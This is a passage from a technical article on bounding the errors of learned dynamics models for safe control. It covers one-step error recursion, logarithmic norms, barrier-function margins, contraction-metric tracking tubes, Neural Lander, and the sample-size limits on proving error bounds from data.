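Engineers can also measure the drift at each planning step directly. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) presents a method for adjusting the electricity use of buildings that uses the errors of recorded rollouts to set a separate margin for each step. According to the paper, Marruedo and colleagues instead used the model's Lipschitz constant to calculate the effect of a bounded one-step error.

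### Barrier functions with an added margin

A control barrier function lets a controller enforce safety at each moment without planning ahead. The function B(x) is zero or positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. For a continuous-time plant, the controller picks an input that keeps B from falling faster than γB. The permitted rate of fall approaches zero as B does, so B never becomes negative.

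The controller can only calculate how fast B would change under the model. The rate of change under the plant is

∇B · f = ∇B · g + ∇B · (f − g) ≥ ∇B · g − ‖∇B‖ε

where ∇B is the gradient of B and the last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the controller enforces the stricter condition

∇B · g(x,u) + γB(x) ≥ ‖∇B‖ε

then the plant satisfies the original one. The term on the right is the margin. Usually the controller looks for the input closest to the one it would otherwise have used, subject to this condition, which is a fast calculation if the model is linear in u.

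For example, suppose a robot must stay at least 10 metres from a wall, its input u is the speed at which it approaches, and its actual speed may differ from u by up to ε = 0.5 m/s. With B = distance − 10 and γ = 0.5 per second, the condition is u ≤ 0.5 × (distance − 10) − 0.5. At 20 metres, the margin lowers the permitted speed from 5 to 4.5 m/s. At 11 metres, the robot has to stop, and any closer, it has to back away. The margin therefore reduces the usable space by ε/γ, which is one metre here.

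The condition fails if the robot must back away but lacks the room or power to do so. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* uses a similar filter, but tightens the constraint by a margin equal to a gradient constant times the model mismatch. A valid input always exists only if the system meets a stricter condition that includes this margin. The paper's stability theorem uses measured values for both the gradient constant and the mismatch.

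Planners can use either method. *SAD-Flower* uses barrier functions with a margin and describes constraint tightening as often simpler to implement. In its experiments, the constraints held reliably without additional tightening, but this is evidence only about those tasks, and a proof still needs a margin.

### Two systems and what their guarantees cover

*System-level Safety Guard* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes the error bound in the controller's choice of input. The controller looks one step ahead and accepts an input only if every possible next state is safe, allowing for errors in the sensors, the actuators and the network's prediction, each within its own box. Interval arithmetic computes a range for each neuron, and three yes-or-no variables record whether the neuron is always on, always off or undecided over that range. Choosing the input then becomes a mixed-integer linear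 program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Li and colleagues proved that the plant's next state is safe whenever this problem has a solution and the error bounds are correct.

The controller was tested in simulation on a point-shaped robot and on a car in a maze. The car's network had two hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons. Its error bound was 0.02 metres for each position coordinate and 1.5 degrees for heading. The heading bound is almost half the largest turn the simulated car can make in one step, which is about 3.2 degrees at top speed and nearly full steering. Solving the problem took 0.14 seconds on average on a laptop, longer than the car's 0.1-second time step.

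The theorem does not guarantee that the car will stay safe, for two reasons. The bound was only the largest error in a dense set of samples, so the error between samples could be larger. The controller also looks only one step ahead, and Li and colleagues note that it may reach a safe state from which no safe input exists.

Problems with integer variables take longer to solve as networks grow. *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (Hu, Lan and Liu, 2024) replaces these variables with polynomial bounds on each neuron and solves the problem 10 to 100 times faster. Its safety result applies to the network and includes no term for the error between the network and the real plant.

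*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) introduces DiffReach, which is fast enough to compute reachable sets for many candidate plans while a robot moves. It represents each set as a linear function of the starting state plus a box for everything the linear part misses. CROWN produces this form for the network, and a related method produces it for ordinary equations, so DiffReach doesn't have to convert the sets to plain boxes between the two. All arrays have a fixed size, which suits graphics processors.

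On a network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons, DiffReach was about 100 times faster over ten steps than a CROWN baseline that linked all the steps together, but the baseline's reachable sets were slightly tighter. Splitting each starting set into eight pieces cut the volume of the reachable sets from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

The largest test was a simulated swarm of six coupled quadcopters, with 72 state variables, over 100 steps. DiffReach took 0.2 seconds, and its sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. For a ten-jointed arm with 40 state variables, the set for the tip was 1.75 times as wide as the simulated spread in one direction and almost twice as wide in the other. The version that handles neural controllers in continuous time does poorly over long horizons. At five times the normal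 horizon, the volume of its sets was a median of 18.6 times that of the sampled ones, and 42% of runs gave infinite sets.

Because DiffReach is differentiable, Shen and Chou could also use it in training, by adding a penalty for large reachable sets to the rollout loss. This made the sets much tighter and the predictions only slightly worse. In simulation, planning with these networks and a penalty for unsafe reachable sets succeeded more often under large disturbances than ordinary planning. On hardware, a Kuka iiwa arm pushed a T-shaped object while the planner updated about 10 times per second, or 5 with an extra refinement step. This shows that the method can run on a real robot, but Shen and Chou call the hardware evaluation qualitative and report no success rate for it.

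Shen and Chou also state that their guarantees apply to the learned dynamics. DiffReach represents uncertainty as a box around the starting state and does not add ε at every step. In the worked example, a one-time error of 0.02 in the starting state would give an upper end of 1.240 at step four, which is safe, while a model error of 0.02 at every step gives 1.3017. Shen and Chou suggest adding a calibrated error bound to the reachable sets, which would be the third step of the algorithm above.

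The same limit applies to verified reinforcement learning on network models. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) trained controllers and proved them safe for 80 steps in a lane-following task, 50 steps in three tasks with obstacles, and 15 steps for a three-dimensional quadcopter. They did this by gradually lengthening the horizon during training, verifying in segments, and using different controllers for different starting states. No competing method was verified beyond 14 steps on any task.

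Wu and colleagues assume the dynamics are a known neural network with no error term, so their guarantee covers the network, not the plant. They attribute part of their gain to fitting the controller closely to the network's fixed dynamics. This may make the proofs fragile, because they did not train the controller to leave room for an error of ε at each of the 80 steps. Adding this error is straightforward, but it is unknown how many steps could still be verified.

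### The cost of a loose bound

The bound must be large enough for the proof to be valid, but a bound that is too large makes the proof useless. In the worked example, at ε = 0.25 the upper end reaches 1.3 after one step, so the program cannot show that even the first step is safe, although the model is safe for five steps. A planner with that margin would reject every plan that starts from 1.0.

Real bounds can also be loose. Even the tighter bound that Wei and colleagues obtained was 16 times the typical error. At the same ratio, the typical error in the worked example, where ε = 0.02, would be 0.00125. If an engineer could use 0.00125 as the bound, they could show that all five steps are safe.

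When an error bound is loose, the cause is often how it depends on the plant. *Neural Barriers* (2026) adds a learned correction to a barrier controller, and the margin grows with the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics missing from the known equations. The controller is therefore overly conservative for plants where this constant is large.

A loose bound can also be dangerous. If the margins leave no acceptable input, the optimisation problem has no solution, but the controller must still act. A car can usually brake, but a quadcopter that switches off its motors will fall. Engineers therefore need a fallback whose safety does not depend on the learned model. Without one, they will be tempted to shrink ε until the planner works again.

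## How a one-step error grows over time

In the worked example of the last section, an error of at most 0.02 per step became a possible drift of 0.086 after four steps. At each step, the model multiplied the existing drift by 1.05 and added a new error of up to 0.02. Drift accumulates in this way in every rollout. Over long horizons, the multiplier matters much more than ε.

### The recursion

Suppose the plant and the model start from the same state and receive the same inputs. The plant follows x(k+1) = f(x(k),u(k)), and the rollout follows x̂(k+1) = g(x̂(k),u(k)). Let e(k) = ‖x(k) − x̂(k)‖ be the error after k steps. To bound the next error, add and subtract g(x,u), the model's prediction from the plant's true state:

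x(k+1) − x̂(k+1) = [f(x,u) − g(x,u)] + [g(x,u) − g(x̂,u)]

The first bracket is the model-plant discrepancy at the true state, so its size is at most ε if (x,u) lies in D. The second compares two outputs of the network whose inputs lie e(k) apart, so its size is at most L·e(k), where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The triangle inequality (a sum is never longer than the lengths of its parts added together) then gives

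e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε

Since e(0) = 0, the error is at most ε after one step, Lε + ε after two, and after K steps

e(K) ≤ ε(1 + L + … + Lᴷ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴷ − 1)/(L − 1)

If L = 1, the sum is Kε. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses this argument to explain why a low one-step error is only an indirect sign that a model is good enough for planning.

The derivation also works with f(x̂,u) as the intermediate term instead of g(x,u). L is then the plant's Lipschitz constant, and ε has to hold at the predicted states instead of the true ones. Engineers can compute the predicted states in advance and check that they lie in D, but the plant has no weights from which to calculate L. The network's L is easier to get, but using it requires the true states to stay in D. Engineers can check this one step at a time, because the plant's state is always within e(k) of the prediction. If every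 state that close to the prediction lies in D with the planned input, the bound holds for one more step.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derive both versions and use whichever constant is smaller. They assume that the one-step bound holds at every state and action, so they don't need the trajectory to stay inside D. Their theorem also covers stochastic plants, and they show that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models.

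With ε = 0.01, the bound depends on L and K as follows.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.0995 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,378 |

For L below 1, the bound does not exceed ε/(1 − L), here 0.1, however long the rollout is. For L above 1, even a much more accurate model extends the planning horizon by relatively little. With L = 1.1 and a tolerable error of 1, a planner can look 25 steps ahead if ε = 0.01 and 48 steps ahead if ε = 0.001. Training on rollouts can reduce the average drift, but it improves this bound only if it lowers ε or L.

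The error bound also depends on how engineers calculate L. For a model of the form x + r(x,u), a quick upper bound on L is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of r. This is never below 1, so it can never show that errors shrink over time. For example, if r = −0.1x, the model is 0.9x and L = 0.9, but the quick method gives 1.1. With a one-step error of 0.01, the error bound after 50 steps is then 11.6 instead of 0.1.

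### Continuous time and the logarithmic norm

If the model predicts a rate of change, the error grows at a rate of at most L·e + ε. Grönwall's inequality says that a quantity obeying such a limit never exceeds the solution of the matching equation, so

e(t) ≤ (ε/L)(exp(Lt) − 1)

For L = 1 per second and ε = 0.01 per second, the bound is 1.47 after 5 seconds. The exponential can only grow, because L is never negative. The systems ẋ = x and ẋ = −x both have L = 1, even though two nearby paths move apart in the first and come together in the second.

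The logarithmic norm separates these cases. Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii introduced it independently in 1958. For a matrix A it is

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h, as h falls to 0

where I is the identity matrix. It measures how fast the system ẋ = Ax can lengthen a vector at a given moment, and it is negative if every vector gets shorter. For the Euclidean norm it equals the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, a formula that *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) uses to bound reachable sets. It always lies between −‖A‖ and ‖A‖, so it is never worse than the Lipschitz constant. For ẋ = −x it is −1.

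To use it, let z = x − x̂. Then ż = A(t)z + w(t), where w is the model's error and A(t) is the average of the network's Jacobian (its matrix of partial derivatives) along the straight line from x̂ to x. Over a short time h, the length of z becomes at most ‖I + hA‖·‖z‖ + hε. Subtracting ‖z‖, dividing by h and letting h shrink gives

de/dt ≤ μ·e + ε

where μ is the largest logarithmic norm of the Jacobian over the region. Kapela and Zgliczynski (2007), in *A Lohner-type algorithm for control systems and ordinary differential inclusions*, prove a more general form that treats groups of state components separately. If μ is negative, the solution is

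e(t) ≤ (ε/|μ|)(1 − exp(−|μ|t)) ≤ ε/|μ|

The error bound now has a fixed limit instead of growing exponentially. For ẋ = −x and ε = 0.01, the error never exceeds 0.01, whereas Grönwall's bound reaches 1.47 after 5 seconds.

A stable system can still have a positive logarithmic norm. For example, in the system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 10x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂, both components eventually decay to zero, but a small x₂ can first push x₁ up, and μ = 4 in the Euclidean norm. Measuring x₂ in units ten times smaller changes the 10 to 1 and lowers μ to −0.5. This gives a constant bound on the error, which is 20ε in the original units, about twice the worst error that can occur.

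So the choice of norm can decide whether the analysis gives a fixed limit on the error over time. *Existence of globally attracting solutions for one-dimensional viscous Burgers equation* (2014), a computer-assisted proof about a fluid equation, changes coordinates for the same reason.

The logarithmic norm can also be used to infer the plant's stability from the model's. *Transient Stability of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics* (2026) proves that adding a function to a system raises its logarithmic norm by at most that function's Lipschitz constant. The plant is the network plus the discrepancy f − g, so if the network has μ = −2 and the discrepancy has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, the plant has μ ≤ −1.5. The bound ε alone is not enough to establish this, because a discrepancy can be small everywhere and still change steeply.

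### Why computed sets grow faster than the true error

The recursion multiplies the error by L at every step, as if the error always pointed in the direction that the model stretches most. Real errors turn. Suppose a model with two states computes each new state from the old one as follows:

x₁(k+1) = 1.5x₂(k), x₂(k+1) = 0.5x₁(k)

A single step can multiply an error by as much as 1.5, so L = 1.5, but two steps together always multiply it by 0.75. With a one-step model error of at most ε = 0.01, the true error never exceeds 0.1, yet the recursion's bound after 50 steps is nearly 13 million. Applying the recursion to pairs of steps keeps the bound from growing without limit here, because the two-step model has L = 0.75.

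The worst case is sometimes realistic. Kapela and Zgliczynski consider an oscillator without friction, ẋ = y and ẏ = −x. If a small constant error acts on it, the state circles a slightly shifted centre and the drift stays small forever. If the error is ε sin t, which has the same frequency as the oscillator, the drift grows without limit. They use this example to warn programmers against treating an unknown error as an unknown constant. A model's error varies along the path, so W has to allow for errors that change over time.

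The other cause of growth is the shapes that programs use to store sets, which have nothing to do with the plant. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) describes how the computed set can grow exponentially while the exact one stays small, which is called the wrapping effect. In the last section's example, a rotating square ended up in a box 16 times too wide after eight steps of 45 degrees. For a turn of θ degrees (up to 90), each new box is cos θ + sin θ times as wide as the last. Shorter steps make the total worse because the program puts a new box around the set more often. With 360 steps of one degree, the box ends up about 480 times too wide.

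*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) shows that boxes carried from step to step are as tight as boxes can be when each step multiplies the state by a matrix with no negative entries. The last section's worked example was of this kind because its output never fell as x rose. Systems that rotate or oscillate lack this property.

Many programs therefore use zonotopes, which are shapes built by adding up line segments. A linear step can rotate a zonotope without loss, but each step's ε adds more segments, and the program eventually has to merge some of them to keep the calculation manageable. If it merges them into a box every time, the wrapping effect returns. *RAZeR* (2026) argues that programs should judge a merge by its effect on later steps as well as the volume it adds immediately.

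The algorithm in Zhang and Yap's *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) covers the set of end states with many small boxes, which together extend beyond the set by no more than a tolerance the user chooses. It works on known equations without a disturbance, but a model with an error bound would add a disturbance at every step.

### Experiments on compounding error

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) tested which properties of a plant or a model make rollouts drift in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*. Their main plant was a simulated linear system with three states, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) plus noise, with all eigenvalues of A equal to ρ. Without input, the state settles if ρ is below 1 and grows without bound if ρ is above 1. They trained networks on single steps from 100 trajectories and tested them with rollouts on 100 others.

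The plant's own dynamics affected the error most. When ρ was well below 1, the error rose over a short horizon and then levelled off, much like the ceiling in the recursion. As ρ approached 1, the predictions got much worse, and above 1 they diverged so fast that Lambert and colleagues could not plot them. Stronger noise raised the level of the error without making it compound faster. That fits the recursion, in which ε scales the whole sum and L sets how fast the error grows.

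They also raised the number of states from 3 to 81 while keeping ρ at 0.5. The error compounded much faster in the larger systems, although their eigenvalues were the same, because the norm of A grew with the number of states. When they rescaled A to keep its norm at the level of the small system, the extra states made little difference to the growth. So checking only that the eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude doesn't rule out large errors before the system settles.

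The type of model mattered less. Ensembles and models that predict the change in state instead of the next state helped on some simulated robots but not on others. On the linear plant, a simple linear model did about as well as the neural networks.

I would put more weight on the linear plant than on the robots, because the robots differ from each other in many ways at once.

The measurements are medians over many trajectories, so they describe typical drift, not the worst case. Lambert and colleagues drew a new input matrix B for every trajectory, so no model could learn how inputs affect the plant. Removing the inputs cut the error about a hundredfold. Where the error leveled off, the predictions were usually already too inaccurate to use for control.

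The tests were repeated on recordings from a real 27-gram quadrotor, mostly of flights that ended in a loss of control, and from a walking robot. On the quadrotor, models trained on data with a lower control frequency predicted better, probably because at high frequency the state changes so little per step that sensor noise hides the change.

### Feedback and contraction metrics

The analysis so far assumes that the plant and the model receive the same inputs. A controller that measures the state can correct the drift. In the last section's example, such a correction lowered the multiplier from 1.05 to 0.5, which limited the drift to 0.04. Feedback can therefore keep the drift bounded even when the plant is unstable.

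For nonlinear systems, engineers often prove this with a contraction metric. This is a matrix M(x), which may vary with the state, that defines the distance between neighbouring states, much as the change of units did above. If a controller makes every such distance shrink at a rate λ or faster, any two paths converge. A control contraction metric is one for which such a controller exists. Roughly, the directions that the inputs cannot influence have to contract by themselves. If the model's error is at most ε, the plant then stays within

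√(m₂/m₁) · ε/λ

of the planned path, where m₁ and m₂ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M over D. The region around the path is the tracking tube. The square root is the price of converting from the metric back to ordinary distance.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, derive the tube for an error bound that grows with distance from the training data. They bound the error at any state and input by the error at a training point plus L_Δ times the distance to that point, choosing the training point that gives the smallest bound. L_Δ is the Lipschitz constant of the discrepancy f − g. Earlier work by Knuth and colleagues needed a plant with as many inputs as states, which rules out most robots.

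This creates a loop. When the plant drifts off the plan, it moves away from the data, and the controller's correction moves the input away from the data too. Both raise the possible error, which raises the drift. Chou and colleagues show that this lowers the contraction rate from λ to

λ − L_Δ · √(m₂/m₁) · (1 + δ)

where δ is the largest correction the controller makes per unit of drift. If this number is positive, the tube has a ceiling, and if it is negative, the tube keeps widening.

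The paper reports λ = 0.09, L_Δ = 0.007, δ = 1.96 and eigenvalues between 0.0909 and 4.786 for its simulated quadrotor. These values give a rate of about −0.06, so the tube widens slowly with time. The bound is still valid for a plan of limited length, but an error that changes by only 0.007 per unit of distance was enough to let the tube widen without limit.

Their planner builds a path from randomly chosen moves, computes the tube around each one, and rejects any move whose tube leaves D or touches an obstacle. They tested it in simulation on a car with 4 states, a quadrotor with 6, and a rope with 22, where the planner had to steer the rope's tail by moving its head. For comparison, they also ran planners that replaced the error bound with the average or largest training error, or that ignored D. The table shows how many runs left the computed tube.

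| Error bound used by the planner | Car, 50 tasks | Quadrotor, 65 tasks | Rope, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with distance from data, stays in D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error, stays in D | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error, stays in D | 0 (no plan for 19) | no plan for any | 6 |
| Largest training error, ignores D | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Grows with distance from data, ignores D | 43 | 65 | 9 |

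The error formula never failed inside D, but it failed in 117 of 125 runs outside D (last row). The largest training error was too small a bound for the rope, and for the quadrotor it was so large that it ruled out every plan.

The guarantee is probabilistic because Chou and colleagues estimate the constants from samples. Each estimate is valid with probability 97.5%, and multiplying five of these probabilities, as they propose, gives about 88%. They could sample random states and inputs throughout the region because the car and quadrotor were simulated, but this is much harder to do safely on a real machine.

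*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) certifies neural controllers in a similar way. It suggests that the closed loop may be more robust than the certificate shows, because its bounds on the network are overestimates.

### Neural Lander

The drone controller in *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) is an early and influential example of a learned model inside a stability proof. Close to the ground, the air pushed down by the rotors changes the lift in ways that standard equations describe poorly. A trained network predicts the missing force from the drone's height, velocity, attitude and motor commands, and the controller subtracts this prediction from the force it requests. Spectral normalisation limits the network's Lipschitz constant, L.

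The proof follows a combined tracking error s, the velocity error plus a gain Λ times the position error. With the predicted force cancelled, s obeys m·ṡ = −K·s + (force error), where m is the drone's mass and K is the controller's gain. One complication is that the network needs the motor commands as an input, while the controller needs the network's output to choose them. The controller therefore uses the previous command, which adds an error of at most L times the change in the command. The theorem has three assumptions:

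1. The desired position, velocity and acceleration are bounded.
2. The command changes between steps by at most ρ‖s‖, for some small ρ.
3. The network's force error is at most ε over a fixed, bounded set of states and commands.

If K > Lρ, the position error then shrinks exponentially until the drone is within

ε / (Λ(K − Lρ))

of its target. (If Λ and K are matrices, the formula uses their smallest eigenvalues.) With a force error of 0.5 newtons, K = 5, Lρ = 1 and Λ = 2, the drone would end up within about 6 centimetres. This is the ceiling ε/|μ| again, with the controller supplying the negative μ.

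The second assumption requires the command to stay constant when the drone is exactly on its path (s = 0), but a drone following a curve has to keep changing its command. Shi and colleagues' argument for the assumption supports a small constant limit c on the change instead. The proof still works with that limit, and the radius becomes (ε + Lc)/(ΛK).

In flight tests on a 1.47-kilogram drone, the controller removed a 13-centimetre height error that had kept the ordinary controller from landing properly. Without spectral normalisation, the network sometimes produced commands that led to a crash. The flights showed that the learned force was useful, but they do not establish the third assumption, which concerns the largest error over the whole set. The training data came from a single flight of about six minutes. Shi and colleagues justified the assumption by citing evidence that neural networks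 generalise well to data similar to their training data.

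## Why measurements alone do not give an error bound

To prove a worst-case error bound, engineers must assume something about the plant's behaviour at the states they didn't measure, however many measurements they take. Shi and colleagues, for example, could not have proved their limit on the Neural Lander's force error without such an assumption, even by flying for longer.

### Between two measurements

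Suppose engineers compare a model of a car with the real car at 20 m/s and 21 m/s, using the same input, and find no error at either speed. The model may match the car at every speed, or it may match except between 20.4 and 20.6 m/s, where a driveline vibration makes the car slow down 3 m/s² harder than predicted. Both cases produce the same two readings, but the smallest valid ε is 0 in the first and 3 m/s² in the second. A third reading at 20.5 m/s would reveal this vibration but would miss a vibration that occurs only between 20.1 and 20.3 m/s. Any finite set of readings leaves gaps, and the readings alone cannot rule out a larger error inside them.

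*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) starts from the fact that a function can take arbitrary values between samples, so it cannot be recovered from them without further information. Usually, this information is a limit on how fast the error can change. Suppose a car model's acceleration error is measured as zero at 20 and 21 m/s. If the error changes by at most 1 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, it cannot exceed 0.5 m/s² between those speeds. If it can change ten times as fast, the same readings only guarantee that it stays within 5 m/s².

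Data can refute an assumed noise limit and Lipschitz constant but can't prove them. Novara and Milanese (2014), in *Control of nonlinear systems*, test whether any function with that constant passes within the noise limit of every reading. If no such function exists, at least one of the two numbers is too small. If one does exist, they call the assumptions validated, which only means that the data haven't contradicted them.

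### Measured slopes are too low

The Lipschitz constant L is by definition at least as large as the slope between any two points. If the readings are exact, the largest slope between any pair of them is therefore a lower bound on L, but a safety proof needs an upper bound. In the car example, the measured slope is zero, but if the error climbs from 0 to 3 m/s² between 20.4 and 20.5 m/s, the true L is at least 30.

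More readings raise the estimate towards L, but never past it. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) calls this a main drawback of a common slope rule, whose estimates never reach an upper bound on L with finitely many samples. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that L is a maximum over the entire space, so statisticians who haven't sampled every point can construct a lower confidence bound for it but not an upper one.

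Choosing the Lipschitz constant L that best fits the data doesn't work either, because a function with a large enough constant can pass exactly through any finite set of points (*From Isotonic to Lipschitz Regression*, 2023). Engineers who estimate L from data therefore have to add a safety margin, and the size of that margin is another assumption.

### The number of samples needed to cover a region

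If the engineers know L for the discrepancy, they can use the same kind of bound as Chou and colleagues. This bound grows with distance from the data, so they need a sample near every point of D to keep it small.

If each component of the state and input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, D is a unit cube in n dimensions. The points within 0.05 of a sample in every coordinate form a cube 0.1 wide, which takes up 0.1ⁿ of the volume of D. Covering D therefore takes at least 10ⁿ samples. The table shows how long it takes to collect them at 50 samples per second.

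| Dimensions | Samples | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 10,000 | 3 minutes |
| 7 (cruise control: six states, one input) | 10 million | 2.3 days |
| 9 | 1 billion | 8 months |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 630 years |

Halving the distance to 0.025 multiplies each count by 2ⁿ. For the walking-robot model that Singh rebuilt, which has 1,824 inputs, the count is 10¹⁸²⁴.

These are minimums for samples placed on a perfect grid, and samples recorded from a moving plant are far from evenly spaced. Even with independent random sampling, it takes about 14 million samples on average to put at least one in each of a million cells. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) gives a general formula for covering a set, in which the dimension also appears in the exponent.

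The number of samples needed depends only on the inputs that affect the error. If the cruise-control model's error depended only on the car's speed and the command, 100 samples would be enough. Known equations can justify ignoring the other inputs, but recorded data alone can't.

Berner and colleagues show that the number of samples needed stays high even if the unknown function is exactly a neural network of known size. For networks with six inputs, three layers of at most 18 neurons and coefficients between −1 and 1, any learning method needs at least 2.2 billion samples to guarantee an error of at most 1/1024 everywhere, even if it chooses each sample after seeing the earlier results. With 15 inputs, seven layers and coefficients up to 2, it needs more samples than there are atoms in the universe.

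The number of samples needed for a small average error grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. In one example, a network trained on 1,000 samples of a function of one variable had an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19, 68 times as large. However, knowing more about the function can make the problem easy, and with tighter limits on the weights, the theorem's exponential growth appears only when the required accuracy is very high.

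### Running the plant many times instead

Engineers could try to avoid the problem by doing without a model. They would start the real plant from many random states, record where it ends up, and estimate the reachable set from the endpoints. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara et al., 2026) proves a lower bound on the number of runs needed to reach a given accuracy. Accuracy here is the Hausdorff distance between the estimate and the true set, which is the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. A guarantee that the estimate misses at most 1% of outcomes would be weaker, because the missed outcomes could lie far from the estimate.

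Their theorem applies if the number of runs N is below

e^{nLT}Rⁿ / (2ⁿ⁺¹rⁿ) · log(1/2δ)

Here n is the number of state variables, L is the Lipschitz constant of the plant's equations, T is the length of a run, and R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starting states. The required accuracy is r, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. Below this threshold, every method of estimating the set from the endpoints is wrong by more than r with probability above δ in at least one case. The theorem requires independent runs, a small enough r, and a starting set without very thin parts.

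For LT = 1, R/r = 10 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 213 runs for two state variables, 7.3 million for six and 4.6×10¹³ for twelve. At one second per run, that takes 84 days for six variables and more than a million years for twelve.

The proof uses two starting sets, each a ball with a small hole in a different place. The plant ẋ = Lx enlarges everything by a factor of e^{LT}, so a hole with a starting radius slightly over 2r·e^{−LT} ends with a radius slightly over 2r. The two final sets are then more than 2r apart, and no estimate can be within r of both. If no run from one set starts where the other has its hole, the endpoints fit both sets equally well. The chance that a run starts there is about (2r·e^{−LT}/R)ⁿ, which is one in 6.3 million for six variables and the numbers above.

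The two cases share the same plant and differ only in where it may start, so the theorem is about reachable sets and does not limit how accurately engineers can learn f. Someone who knows the starting set and has a valid error bound can compute an over-approximation of the reachable set without any runs, which is a good reason to want a model. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and Liu and colleagues note that a particular plant may need far fewer runs.

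Random testing can miss a region where a learned model is inaccurate. Suppose D is a six-dimensional ball and the model is accurate everywhere except in a smaller ball inside it, one tenth as wide. A sample drawn uniformly from D lands in the smaller ball with probability one in a million. A test on a million such samples therefore has about a 37% chance of missing it entirely, in which case the model appears accurate throughout D.

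Plants whose trajectories converge need fewer runs. A follow-up paper, *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026), replaces L with the one-sided Lipschitz constant μ, which plays the same role as the logarithmic norm and is negative for such plants. With six state variables and the same fine accuracy, changing μT from 1 to −1 reduces the number of runs by a factor of about 160,000. In a simulation of a plant that spirals inwards, with L = 4.12 and μ = −1, the estimation error fell to 13% of its starting value over two time units, whereas calculating with L gives a predicted 3,800-fold increase.

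They also simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints, which have four, six and eight state variables. According to their fitted curves, halving the error took about 8 times as many runs for the two-jointed arm and 25 times as many for the four-jointed one. Choosing new starting states based on earlier results reduced these factors to about 5 and 19. The theorem doesn't cover such adaptive methods, so there is only experimental evidence that their factors also grow with the number of dimensions.

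### Noise, contact, hidden states and wear

The argument so far assumes exact measurements and a plant that is a fixed function of x and u. Neither assumption holds for real sensors and plants.

Sensor noise limits how small an error engineers can detect. If a speed sensor is accurate to ±0.05 m/s, an acceleration calculated from two readings 0.1 seconds apart can be wrong by 1 m/s². A model that seems to be off by 0.8 m/s² may therefore be perfect or off by as much as 1.8 m/s². Engineers can average out random noise, but only by bringing the plant back to the same state many times, which takes many more samples.

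Noise also distorts slopes, especially between readings that are close together. Fagiano and Novara (2013), in *Identification of nonlinear controllers from data*, subtract twice the estimated noise limit from the difference between each pair of readings before dividing by the distance. They prove that the largest slope then converges to L, but only as the readings fill the region and the noise comes arbitrarily close to its limits throughout it.

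Contact and dry friction make the dynamics jump. For example, 2 newtons of dry friction accelerate a 1-kilogram block at −2 m/s² when it slides right and at +2 m/s² when it slides left. A continuous network that predicts the acceleration from the velocity cannot reproduce this jump, so its error near zero velocity must reach 2 m/s², however it was trained. This error adds little to the average because the block spends little time near zero velocity. The plant also has no finite L there. Novara and Milanese allow engineers to treat a bounded jump as part of the noise, but the larger noise limit then applies everywhere, even far from the jump.

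Measurements can also miss parts of the plant that come into play only occasionally. A car's suspension may hit a rubber stop only after 8 centimetres of travel, so recordings from smooth roads contain no information about the stop's stiffness. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, study this kind of problem for plants whose next state is a weighted sum of known functions plus bounded noise, where only the weights are unknown.

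Earlier work had found a plant whose dynamics are made of straight-line pieces and whose weights engineers cannot reliably learn from random inputs. Musavi and colleagues found further examples with infinitely differentiable functions, so ordinary smoothness is not enough. Random inputs do work, under conditions on stability and noise, if the functions are real-analytic, meaning that they equal a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials and sines are examples. A real-analytic function cannot be exactly zero over a whole region and nonzero outside it, as the force from the rubber stop is. Engineers have to judge from a real machine's construction whether its dynamics are real-analytic.

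Hidden states are variables that affect the plant but are missing from x, such as brake friction or the road surface. If the same brake pressure slows a car at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one, a model without an input for the road surface is off by at least 1 m/s² on one of them. The difference would appear as unexplained scatter in recordings that cover both surfaces, but not in recordings from dry roads alone.

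Fagiano and Novara use a disturbance term to cover outside influences, neglected dynamics and missing measurements, and they assume it stays within a bounded set. Musavi and colleagues treat wind on a drone as bounded noise. Both assumptions are sensible, but nobody can work out how strong the gusts will be from a month of recordings in calm weather. Similarly, an error bound measured on new tyres and brake pads may not hold for worn ones.

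### A good fit to recordings can mislead

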